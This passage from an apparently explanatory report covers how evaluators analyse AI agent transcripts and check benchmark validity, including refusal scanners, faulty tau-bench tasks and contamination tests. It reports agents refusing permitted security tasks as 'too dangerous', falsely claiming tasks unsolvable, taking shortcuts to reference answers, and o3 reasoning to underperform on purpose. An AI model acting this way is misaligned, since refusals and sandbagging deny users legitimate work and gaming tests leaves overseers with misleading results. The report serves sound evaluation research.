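| Answer in the wrong format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

OpenCode and CORE-Agent had three runs each and the other two scaffolds had two each, so the totals are not directly comparable. Agents in OpenCode mostly got stuck on software and ran out of time, while agents in CORE-Agent mostly finished but reported the wrong number.

Assigning a failure to a category does not establish whether the model, the item, the settings or the grader caused it. In one task, Opus 4.6 with Claude Code traced a crash to a limit on file path length, fixed it and computed the right answer, but the 45-minute time limit expired before the harness collected the answer. The results file records this as a failure, although the time limit setting caused it. On the same task, GPT-5.4 with CORE-Agent found its data folder empty because of broken links. Instead of repairing them, it searched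 the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure from a different experiment. The environment caused the initial problem, but the model handled it badly.

Each of the three models solved every task with at least one scaffold, so none of the 56 failures shows that a task was beyond the model. Some of these successes may be luck, since each model had several tries.

Equal scores can also come from different failures. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, failing seven of 39 tasks with each. The two sets of results differed on 12 tasks, so it failed only one task with both.

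### Seven steps, from low scores to a scanner

Fifty-six failures are few enough to read, but a large agent evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and evaluators then need scanners. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and several other organisations set out a procedure in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026).

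1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Collect the transcripts in a searchable database.
3. Explore them, first by hand and then with simple automatic searches.
4. Turn the general question into a specific one with signals that a scanner can detect.
5. Build the scanner.
6. Validate it against human labels.
7. Use the results.

Their example uses Cybench, a set of 40 computer security tasks in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text called a flag. They ran each task ten times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and no limit on the number of submissions. They wanted to check whether the evaluation had worked as intended before drawing conclusions about the models' hacking ability. In the second step, they removed empty and incomplete runs. That is sensible when a network fault ended the run, but the problem the evaluator is looking for can also cut a run short, so it is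 worth checking why each one stopped.

The scores were lower than the researchers had expected. When they read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway through. To see how common this was, they wrote a keyword scanner that searched the models' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The scanner found a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in many ways, some without an obvious keyword. Keywords can also produce false alarms, since an agent may call code dangerous while attacking it.

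The general question, whether the evaluation had worked, was now a specific one about refusals. Dubois and colleagues wrote a prompt for a model-based scanner with four categories:

- No refusal: the agent makes a real effort to solve the task.
- Partial refusal: it refuses at some point but still makes meaningful progress.
- Indirect refusal: it avoids the task without openly refusing.
- Critical refusal: it keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

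The scanner read whole transcripts, because an agent that refuses at first may comply later. The researchers tried it on ten transcripts, then on ten more. Sometimes the scanner carried on with the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript, so they clarified its job in the prompt.

To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled a quarter of the dataset by hand. On 400 samples, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the correct one of the four labels 99.0% of the time. The guide names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanner's model, so it is unclear which produced these figures.

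The review also found a behaviour that the categories had not covered. Some models abandoned a task and claimed that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. Dubois and colleagues added this to the definition of indirect refusal. This is reasonable, but such a claim is sometimes true, and then the transcript is evidence of a faulty item or environment. Someone has to check the claim before counting it as a refusal.

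### Which transcripts to read

A random sample gives an unbiased picture of what usually happens, but it will contain few of the rare cases that explain the most. Dubois and colleagues recommend adding transcripts chosen for a reason:

- passes as well as failures, and both short and long attempts
- items with mixed results over repeated attempts
- attempts that ended close to a token or step limit, or that contain tool errors
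- passes that took suspiciously few steps, which may involve a shortcut
- failures on easy items by a model that solved harder ones

Reading only the start and end of each transcript lets a reader cover more transcripts, though it is worth reading some in full. To understand a particular event, such as a refusal, it is often enough to read the few messages before and after it.

The records around the transcript matter too. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents assist with harmful requests, error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", so the models could tell they were being tested. Researchers discovered this only later.

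### Validating a scanner on held-out labels

Like any model grader, a scanner can be biased or wrong, so evaluators need to compare its labels with people's. They run the scanner, select transcripts from every category it assigned, and have people label these without seeing its verdicts. One careful person is enough to label something objective, such as whether a tool call failed, but several people should label each transcript for something subjective, such as the quality of advice, because they will disagree.

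The selection has to include transcripts that the scanner did not flag. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts and people confirm 45 of them, for a precision of 90%. If people read a random 100 of the 950 unflagged transcripts and find the behaviour in two, about 19 of the 950 probably contain it. The scanner has therefore found 45 of roughly 64 cases, a recall of about 70%.

The labels also need to be held out, meaning nobody used them to improve the scanner. In the Cybench example, Dubois and colleagues changed the definition of indirect refusal after reviewing the validation results, then compared the new scanner with the same validation set. The F1 score of 0.998 is for the old definition, and testing the new one on held-out data would require fresh labels. The difference is probably small for refusals this clear-cut, but it could be large for a vaguer behaviour, such as an agent's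 awareness that it is in a test.

How accurate the scanner must be depends on its purpose. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scanner that looks for coding agents that delete databases. People can easily check the few cases it flags, so false alarms do little harm and the scanner should miss as few real cases as possible. A study of whether a behaviour affects success needs a more accurate scanner, because false alarms and missed cases both bias the result.

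To make a scanner easier to check, Dubois and colleagues suggest that it should give its explanation before its verdict and cite the lines it relied on, since models sometimes report content that is not in the transcript. An "other" category can catch behaviour that the designers did not foresee. Much of this advice is based on practical experience, and Dubois and colleagues list several basic questions that still need research, including how many labels a validation set needs and how much accuracy falls on long transcripts.

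### Refusals counted as failures

An agent that refuses a hacking task gets the same score as one that tries and fails. This makes sense for measuring how much help a user would get, but it understates what the model could do. Kirgis and colleagues cite earlier work at the UK's AI Security Institute in which both open refusals and quiet disengagement lowered models' measured ability on a security evaluation.

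Suppose a model makes 400 attempts, solves 100 and refuses 60. Its score is 25% if refusals count as failures and 29% if the evaluator excludes them. The second figure assumes that the model would have solved the refused tasks at the same rate as the others, which is doubtful, since models may refuse the most harmful tasks and these may also be the hardest. Without that assumption, the evaluator knows only that the model would have scored between 25% and 40% if it had refused nothing. To narrow the range, evaluators can rerun the refused tasks with a different prompt or, if the developer agrees, with a version of the model that has fewer safeguards.

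### Faulty tasks in tau-bench

Kirgis and colleagues analysed transcripts from the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer and has to follow the airline's written policy. The transcripts came from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all using the same simple scaffold.

They began with tasks that agents almost never passed (less than 5% of the time) and tasks on which the stronger agents did relatively worse. From these they wrote a rubric that blames the benchmark for a failure only if the agent obeyed the written policy, did what the customer reasonably wanted, and failed because of a problem in the task or its reference answer. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric to failed attempts, using a transcript-search tool called Docent, and people then checked every task. They found faults in 25 of the 50:

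| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer conflicts with the policy | 9 | It includes a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | They don't specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grading has an error | 8 | The tool for cabin upgrades changes only the price |

Averaged over the 13 models, pass^5 was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The other 25 tasks were faulty, and the average on them must have been about 1.6%. Agents almost never passed a faulty task five times in a row, so removing those tasks nearly doubled the score. The correction removed tasks on which good behaviour earned no credit. It didn't change how the agents behaved, although Kirgis and colleagues describe the effect as under-elicitation.

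As in other audits that begin with failures, dismissing a hard but fair task would also have raised the score. The reviewers' list has some independent support. A team at Amazon had already audited the same tasks, though Kirgis and colleagues learned this only after finishing their own analysis. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are among the 25 on the reviewers' list. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks (Cohen's kappa 0.64). This is good evidence that a large part of the benchmark is faulty, but the exact number of tasks flagged depends on the reviewers.

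The models were less selective. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 on the human list, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have thrown out 12 tasks that people considered sound.

### Customers who press for an exception

The second part of the study tested whether the corrected score predicts how an agent would handle real customers, who will try to talk it into breaking the rules. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. A scanner searched for attempts in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Its rubric excluded violations the customer had not pressed for, such as cancelling the wrong booking by mistake.

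Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline that compared only their scores would have missed this difference. The ratio is imprecise because it comes from only 13 tasks, but a fourfold gap matters a great deal if many customers learn to insist.

### Scoring faults that only strong agents reveal

Many grading errors stay hidden until agents are good enough to reach the right answer. When researchers built CORE-Bench, the best agent scored about 20%. They had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of another run. With three runs, the standard formula is

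interval = mean ± 4.97 × *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the three results. If the code gives exactly the same result every time, *s* is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single number. An agent whose answer differed in a distant decimal place then failed. Other tasks were worded loosely enough to have a second valid answer.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that these problems affected eight tasks. In a ninth, the code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. Together, the problems in these nine tasks account for the rise in Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. The team concluded that automatic grading is adequate for most of a benchmark, but that people should check the last fifth or so of the tasks by hand, because grading errors are often why they remain unsolved.

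Later analysis found more faults, some of which may have raised scores. Nadgir and colleagues searched the transcripts of strong agents for runs wrongly marked as failures and for passes the agent had not earned. They found 15 errors in the tasks and another 20 tasks with shortcuts. In some cases, an agent could read the answer from saved output without running the paper's code, so Opus 4.5's 95% may include some unearned passes. On the corrected benchmark of 39 tasks, however, the best agent still scored 100% and the next several scored 97.4%, so the shortcuts do not explain the high scores.

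METR had a similar problem with HCAST, its collection of mostly software tasks that human professionals have timed. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. In January 2026, METR revised the wider set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons, most of which come from HCAST (METR, 2026). It removed 15 of the 170 tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. Some of the updates changed only the estimate of how long a person would need to complete the task.

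### Findings from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In the largest of these studies (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues collected 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine agent benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They used Docent to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks: CORE-Bench, SciCode (scientific programming) and AssistantBench (web research).

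Some of the problems were in the test setup. AssistantBench instructs agents to leave the answer blank if they can't find the information, but the scaffold instructed them to return an answer and mark the attempt as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models then submitted an explanation for having no answer, which the grader marked wrong. The benchmark's instruction not to guess also made Claude Opus 4.1 withhold answers even when it had found the right information. On tau-bench, one official scaffold included test items among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues learned this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.

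Other problems were in the agents' behaviour. In eight cases, an agent on AssistantBench found the reference answer online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. In customer service transcripts, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. A wrong booking and a polite admission of failure both score zero, although only the wrong booking costs the customer money.

They also counted how often certain behaviours occurred. Agents on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench violated an explicit instruction in their final answer in over 60% of failed tasks. Across the three benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. A task can fall into both groups, so the percentages can't be added together. They also don't show that the violations and obstacles caused the failures.

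### Relating a behaviour to the outcome

The first step is to compare how common the behaviour is among passes and among failures. If 40% of failed runs and 40% of successful ones met an obstacle in the environment, obstacles probably don't explain the failures. The same comparison shows whether cheating has inflated a score. If nearly all attempts to cheat are in failed runs, as CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified, cheating has added little to the score, even if it is common.

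The next is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with the behaviour / success rate without it.

Nadgir and colleagues compared two ways agents dealt with broken code on CORE-Bench. Agents that found the cause and fixed it succeeded 95.2% of the time, and agents that abandoned the code and rewrote it succeeded 67.8% of the time. The risk ratio is 1.4 for success but 6.7 for failure (32.2% divided by 4.8%), so it is clearer to report the two rates along with any ratio.

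Neither prevalence nor a risk ratio shows cause. Suppose agents make 100 attempts at easy tasks and 100 at hard ones, and sometimes check their answers. Checking has no effect at all, but agents do it more often on easy tasks, where they have tokens to spare:

| | Checked | Did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 72 of 80 succeed (90%) | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) |
| Hard tasks | 6 of 20 succeed (30%) | 24 of 80 succeed (30%) |
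| All tasks | 78 of 100 succeed (78%) | 42 of 100 succeed (42%) |

The overall risk ratio is 1.86, even though checking made no difference on either kind of task. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that verified their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Verification may well help, but differences in task difficulty alone could produce numbers of this size.

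They also found that agents which corrected an error partway through an attempt were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Part of that ratio may follow from the definition, because if an error makes success impossible until the agent fixes it, every success after such an error includes a correction.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by comparing attempts at the same task. When Nadgir and colleagues looked only at the 26 tasks on which agents had tried both approaches, direct fixes still succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%. Task difficulty therefore explains little of the gap. But better models and scaffolds may use direct fixes more, and an agent may resort to a rewrite only after a fix has failed. With enough data, a regression can adjust for the model, the scaffold and the task together, but not for unrecorded causes.

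The most direct test is to change one thing and rerun the evaluation. The research lab Transluce saw agents fail security tasks because the scaffold lacked some Python packages. It measured a 10% improvement after installing them, according to Kirgis and colleagues. To test whether verification helps, an evaluator could require it in a random half of the attempts.

### Objections to transcript analysis

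Kirgis and colleagues argue that no agent evaluation is credible without transcript analysis, and they answer three objections.

One objection to reading transcripts is that designers should simply build better benchmarks, since most of the faults described here were in the tasks, tools or graders. Those who recommend reading transcripts reply that designers can't foresee everything a capable agent will do. For example, CORE-Bench's designers checked every paper by hand and still missed faults that appeared only once agents became good at the tasks. Better design reduces the number of surprises, and designers learn what to improve by reading transcripts.

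A second objection is that only outcomes matter, so an agent that gets the right result by an unexpected route has still succeeded. This is a fair point when the result can be checked completely and the same route will be available in real use. It is wrong when the route exists only in the test, such as finding the reference answer online, or when the agent does damage along the way. In one study that Kirgis and colleagues cite, web agents broke a stated policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed.

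The third is that scanners are models too, so they have the same problems as model graders, and they cost money that could pay for more attempts. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one defined behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, and that a scanner reads the transcript only a few times, whereas the agent processes its growing history at every step. The tau-bench results support both sides. The models found nearly all the faulty tasks, which made the human review manageable, but their verdicts were not good enough to use without it.

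A scanner also finds only what someone thought to look for, and only in the attempts that exist. Nadgir and colleagues built a second set of CORE-Bench tasks from other fields, such as physics and engineering, and cleaned it by reading the transcripts of three agents. When they ran 12 more agents on the remaining 24 tasks and read the transcripts of the failed attempts, they had to remove another five tasks.

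Some causes of failure are visible only in a model's written reasoning. In a test by the safety organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on science questions and should deliberately get some wrong. Someone who saw only its answers would think it didn't know the science. Such evidence may become scarcer. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

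## Checking what a benchmark measures

A score can mislead if the items don't measure the ability the benchmark is named for, even when the items are sound, the grader is reliable and the confidence interval is narrow. This is a failure of construct validity. For example, a model might pass a vision test by using clues in the wording of the questions.

### The parts of construct validity

The idea comes from psychology, where researchers measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality traits. Four parts of it matter most for benchmarks:

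- Content validity is whether the items cover the important aspects of the construct. SWE-bench Verified has low content validity as a test of software engineering in general, because all its items ask for changes to existing Python projects.
- Convergent validity is whether scores agree with those on other tests of the same construct. Models that do well on GSM8K should also do well on GSM1k, a privately written set of similar problems.
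- Discriminant validity is whether scores differ from those on tests of other constructs. If a truthfulness benchmark ranks models in the same order as a test of general knowledge, it may be measuring knowledge.
- Predictive validity is whether scores predict performance outside the test. METR's review of SWE-bench patches is evidence against it, since project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed.

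A benchmark can have one of these and lack another. The bar exam covers much of the law, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2023.

### Evidence in 445 benchmark papers

To find out how often designers check validity, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522. Then 29 experts read those papers, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each one they kept.

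| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the construct | 78.2% |
| Used exact match for at least part of the scoring | 81.3% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

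The 53.4% comes from a lenient count, which includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52 on a sample of 46), so small differences between these shares mean little. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without a conference paper.

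### Removing an input that the task should need

Questions about images should become very hard without the images. Evaluators can test this by rerunning the benchmark without them and comparing the new score with the original score and the score expected from guessing.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models this way on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy, although the paper's counts for three of the benchmarks imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half. On a separate set of 200 questions about images they hadn't been given, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time.

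ReXVQA is a set of questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on its public questions and answers, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat every frontier model tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The text must therefore contain strong clues to the answers, as the options alone do in some multiple-choice tests. This doesn't show that the frontier models used those clues, since they had no such training.

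Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. They did this for three models and three benchmarks, two of which appear here:

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
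| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

After filtering, GPT-5.1's 8-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro disappeared, which suggests that GPT-5.1 had relied more on the text. But the filter removed about three quarters of each benchmark, and many of those questions may need the image, since models can answer correctly by chance. If three models guess at random among five options, at least one of them will be right on 49% of the questions. The filter also keeps questions that the models answered incorrectly from the text alone, which could explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on what remained of MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute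 measures.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows how much guessing can affect such a filter. For 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, while random guessing would have produced 69.9%. For open-ended questions, which are much harder to guess, the figure was 17.5%. Open-ended questions therefore give a better estimate of how many items a model can solve from the text alone.

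How the image is removed also affects the score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when they left the image out without comment. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA fell from 94% to 50% on 300 yes-or-no questions because it answered "no" to all of them. A score at chance can reflect a default answer, so it doesn't prove that the questions contain no clues.

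Some benchmarks depend more clearly on the image. On the original questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models lost 34 to 61 points without it. In *HumanVQA* (2026), model accuracy ranged from 57% to 94% with the image and from 49% to 60% without it. Even when the drop is large, some items can be answered without the image. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, found that the text of such items often states the decisive facts or that the options reveal the answer. These items may still be good science questions, but a correct answer to one is poor evidence that a model can interpret the image.

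### Changing details that should not matter

If a model can reason through a word problem, it should also solve the problem when the names and numbers change. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that uses templates to generate 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions. The 25 models generally did worse on the variants, and adding one irrelevant clause to a problem lowered accuracy by up to 65%. They concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

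Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open-weight models. Using a mixed-effects model, they found a significant change for only eight. When they adjusted for the variants containing larger numbers than the originals, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. One small model, phi-2, did equally well on both sets when it could write code to do the calculations, so its problem was probably arithmetic.

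This weakens the original conclusion but doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, the comparison can miss a real drop of a few points. The models were also all small and are now old.

A newer model shows a much smaller effect. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems. The model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the changed versions. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the changed version in five. The pairs share 100 templates, so they provide weaker evidence than 1,000 independent pairs would.

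Evaluators can also vary how severe a change is. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses 4,473 altered versions of 100 problems and records the mildest level of change at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the originals. Of the four models tested, the stronger ones handled rewording, typing errors and new layouts well. All four fell below the threshold when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. They also did badly on problems with an impossible premise, which they answered instead of rejecting.

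Whether those last two changes "should not matter" depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A model that obeys an added command to ignore the problem has not necessarily failed at arithmetic, so evaluators need to decide on the right response before they make the change.

Changing programming tasks has a larger effect on current agents. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a replication in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have been trained too narrowly on tasks like the originals, but the altered tasks may also be harder. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators would need to know how much harder the changes make the tasks for people, or for a model that had never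 seen the originals.

Designers face a trade-off when they write variants of a problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers change the mathematics of a problem as well as its wording. *GSM-SEM* (2026) instead rewrites problems so that the final answer stays the same and no new reference answer is needed. But a model can then pass by recognising the problem and recalling the answer it memorised.

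### Testing for contamination

The most direct test for contamination compares old items with new ones. GSM1k contains new problems written in the style of GSM8K and kept private. Several families of models scored up to 13% lower on the new set, according to *NitiBench+* (2026). Comparing problems by publication date can also reveal contamination. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. It regularly solved those from before September 5, 2021, but none of the later ones.

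Both comparisons assume that the old and new items are equally hard. *CleanScore* (2026) states this assumption explicitly for a related test, which compares a model's accuracy on the public wording of a question with its accuracy on independently written versions that have the same answer and require the same reasoning. A gap in accuracy can arise because the model memorised the public wording or because the new versions are harder, and the scores alone can't separate the two causes. A model may also have memorised an item well enough to answer a reworded version, which would hide the contamination.

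Another approach is to see whether a model can reproduce the items. In slot guessing, the evaluator hides part of an item, such as one of the wrong options, and asks the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro this way. The models guessed the hidden part correctly much less often for newly generated items than for items from existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones correctly, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove memorisation.

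*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* has stronger evidence from four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other items from the same test. An item counted as leaked only if the complete question and reference answer matched, ignoring spacing and capitalization. After one programming problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, including a typo in the original.

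| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval items leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K items leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| MATH-500 items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

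Marking the leaked items wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last. This adjusted score is a lower limit, because a model may be able to solve an item it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91% to 17%, but 80% of the test items were leaked. The published figures imply that it solved about 92% of the leaked items and 86% of the others. That gap is a better guide to the effect of memorisation than the fall to 17%, although the model may have memorised some of the other items without writing them out. For the same reason, the zeros for MATH-500 don't prove that no model had seen it.

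Agents can also reveal knowledge of hidden tests. In one task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, the agent has to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task doesn't mention them. Many textbooks give standard ranges, so this example is weak evidence by itself. But Schaeffer and Räuker had found that when they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the old rule. In the replication, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

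### Private holdouts and canary strings

A private holdout is a set of items that the designers never publish. *NitiBench+*, a Thai legal benchmark, has a public validation set, a private test set for the leaderboard, and a reserve. For 13 models, scores on the validation and test sets differed by at most 0.16 points. If a later model does far better on the public set than on the private one, it has probably trained on the public questions. *GIM* (2026) compared ability estimates from its public and private items for 47 model configurations. The estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, with no sign that training on the public items had raised scores.

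Comparing scores on public and private items is harder to interpret if the two sets differ in difficulty. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public items and 112 private ones. Models scored on average 3.8 points lower on the public items, but this doesn't rule out contamination. If those items were 6 points harder, contamination could have raised scores on them by about 2 points unnoticed. *AusClinBench* therefore doesn't treat the comparison as a contamination test. The 3.8-point gap could instead serve as a baseline for checking whether the gap changes in later models.

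A holdout can't detect training on similar items, because such training raises scores on both the public set and the holdout. Running a holdout through a company's API sends the questions to that company. Keeping the items private also makes errors harder to find, since outsiders can't check them.

Bean and colleagues recommend adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to the benchmark's files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Evaluators can test whether a model can complete the string. If it can, it was almost certainly trained on a document containing the string, though a model that fails the test may still have been trained on a copy of the items without it. Designers can also publish a hash of the private items, a short code computed from the file, so others can later verify that nobody has changed them.

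### Inspecting what items demand

None of these tests shows whether the items cover the construct, so someone has to examine the items themselves. Brand and Denain did this for SWE-bench Verified and found that nearly half of its items come from the web framework Django and over four fifths from five projects. Reviewers had estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of the fixes. Brand and Denain concluded that the benchmark mainly tests small bug fixes in well-known projects. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can design a large system or work in an unfamiliar language.

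ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, quantifies this kind of inspection. A language model follows written rubrics to rate each item's demands on 18 general scales, which cover abilities such as reasoning and attention as well as knowledge of different fields. Evaluators then compare the tested model's success rates across levels of demand. If a model solves 90% of items at reasoning level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, its reasoning ability is about 3, the level at which it succeeds half the time. It will probably fail a new item at level 5, even if the item needs little specialist knowledge.

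Item response theory infers difficulty from models' results, whereas ADeLe rates each item's content and can therefore make predictions about items no model has tried. However, the ratings can be wrong, and a memorised answer to a demanding item will look like high ability. Bean and colleagues suggest a similar approach for GSM8K, with separate ratings for the reading comprehension and logical reasoning each problem requires.

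### Correlations and latent factors

Statistical methods instead look for patterns in the scores. If models that do well on one test of reasoning also do well on others, an underlying ability may explain it. Factor analysis estimates a few such abilities, called latent factors, from many benchmark scores:

score of model *j* on test *i* = *λ*ᵢ₁*f*₁ⱼ + *λ*ᵢ₂*f*₂ⱼ + … + error.

Here *f*₁ⱼ is the model's level on the first factor, and the loading *λ*ᵢ₁ is how strongly test *i* depends on that factor. Researchers estimate both from the scores, then name each factor by looking at which tests load on it.

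*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied this to 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. Part of this came from model size, since larger models tend to do better at everything. If two tests each correlate at 0.7 with size and share nothing else, they will still correlate at 0.49 with each other. After Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

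An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the tasks' shared variation. Ilić and Gignac had earlier interpreted a factor of this kind as "artificial general ability". Kearns argues that it is mostly a proxy for the size of the AI model, and proposes a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence scores through an S-shaped curve. The three main factors in this statistical model explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

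The evidence against a general ability is weaker than this suggests. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left out size, the three main factors explained almost the same shares of the variation as when size was included, so adding size wasn't what broke up the dominant factor. Size also explained only about half of the variation in that factor. Even if the correlation with size were perfect, larger models could still have more general ability.

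A more useful test is to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. Kearns's model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), so the results don't establish which set of factors is right.

### Where the methods disagree

Grouping tasks by reading their items can give different results from grouping them by models' scores. Counting objects, parsing dates and recommending films all load strongly on Kearns's first factor, but someone who read those tasks would probably not put film recommendations with the other two. The three tasks may share a requirement that a reader would miss, or they may become easier at about the same model size. Changing the set of models could also change the factors, even though the items' requirements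 would stay the same.

Tests of contamination can also disagree. If a model reproduces an item word for word, that is strong evidence it has seen the item, but this test misses models that trained on paraphrases or close imitations. Altering the items can reveal this broader overfitting, but scores may also drop because the altered items are harder. If a model fails the altered items and can't reproduce the originals, the results are evidence of a narrow skill but not of leaked test data.

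### Safety scores that track capability

Discriminant validity is especially important for safety benchmarks, because companies may cite the scores as evidence that a model is safe. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reports that a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, "Safetywashing", found high correlations between models' general capability and their scores on many safety benchmarks. These included TruthfulQA and ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. A developer could therefore raise a model's score on such a benchmark by making the model more capable in general, and present the gain as progress on safety.

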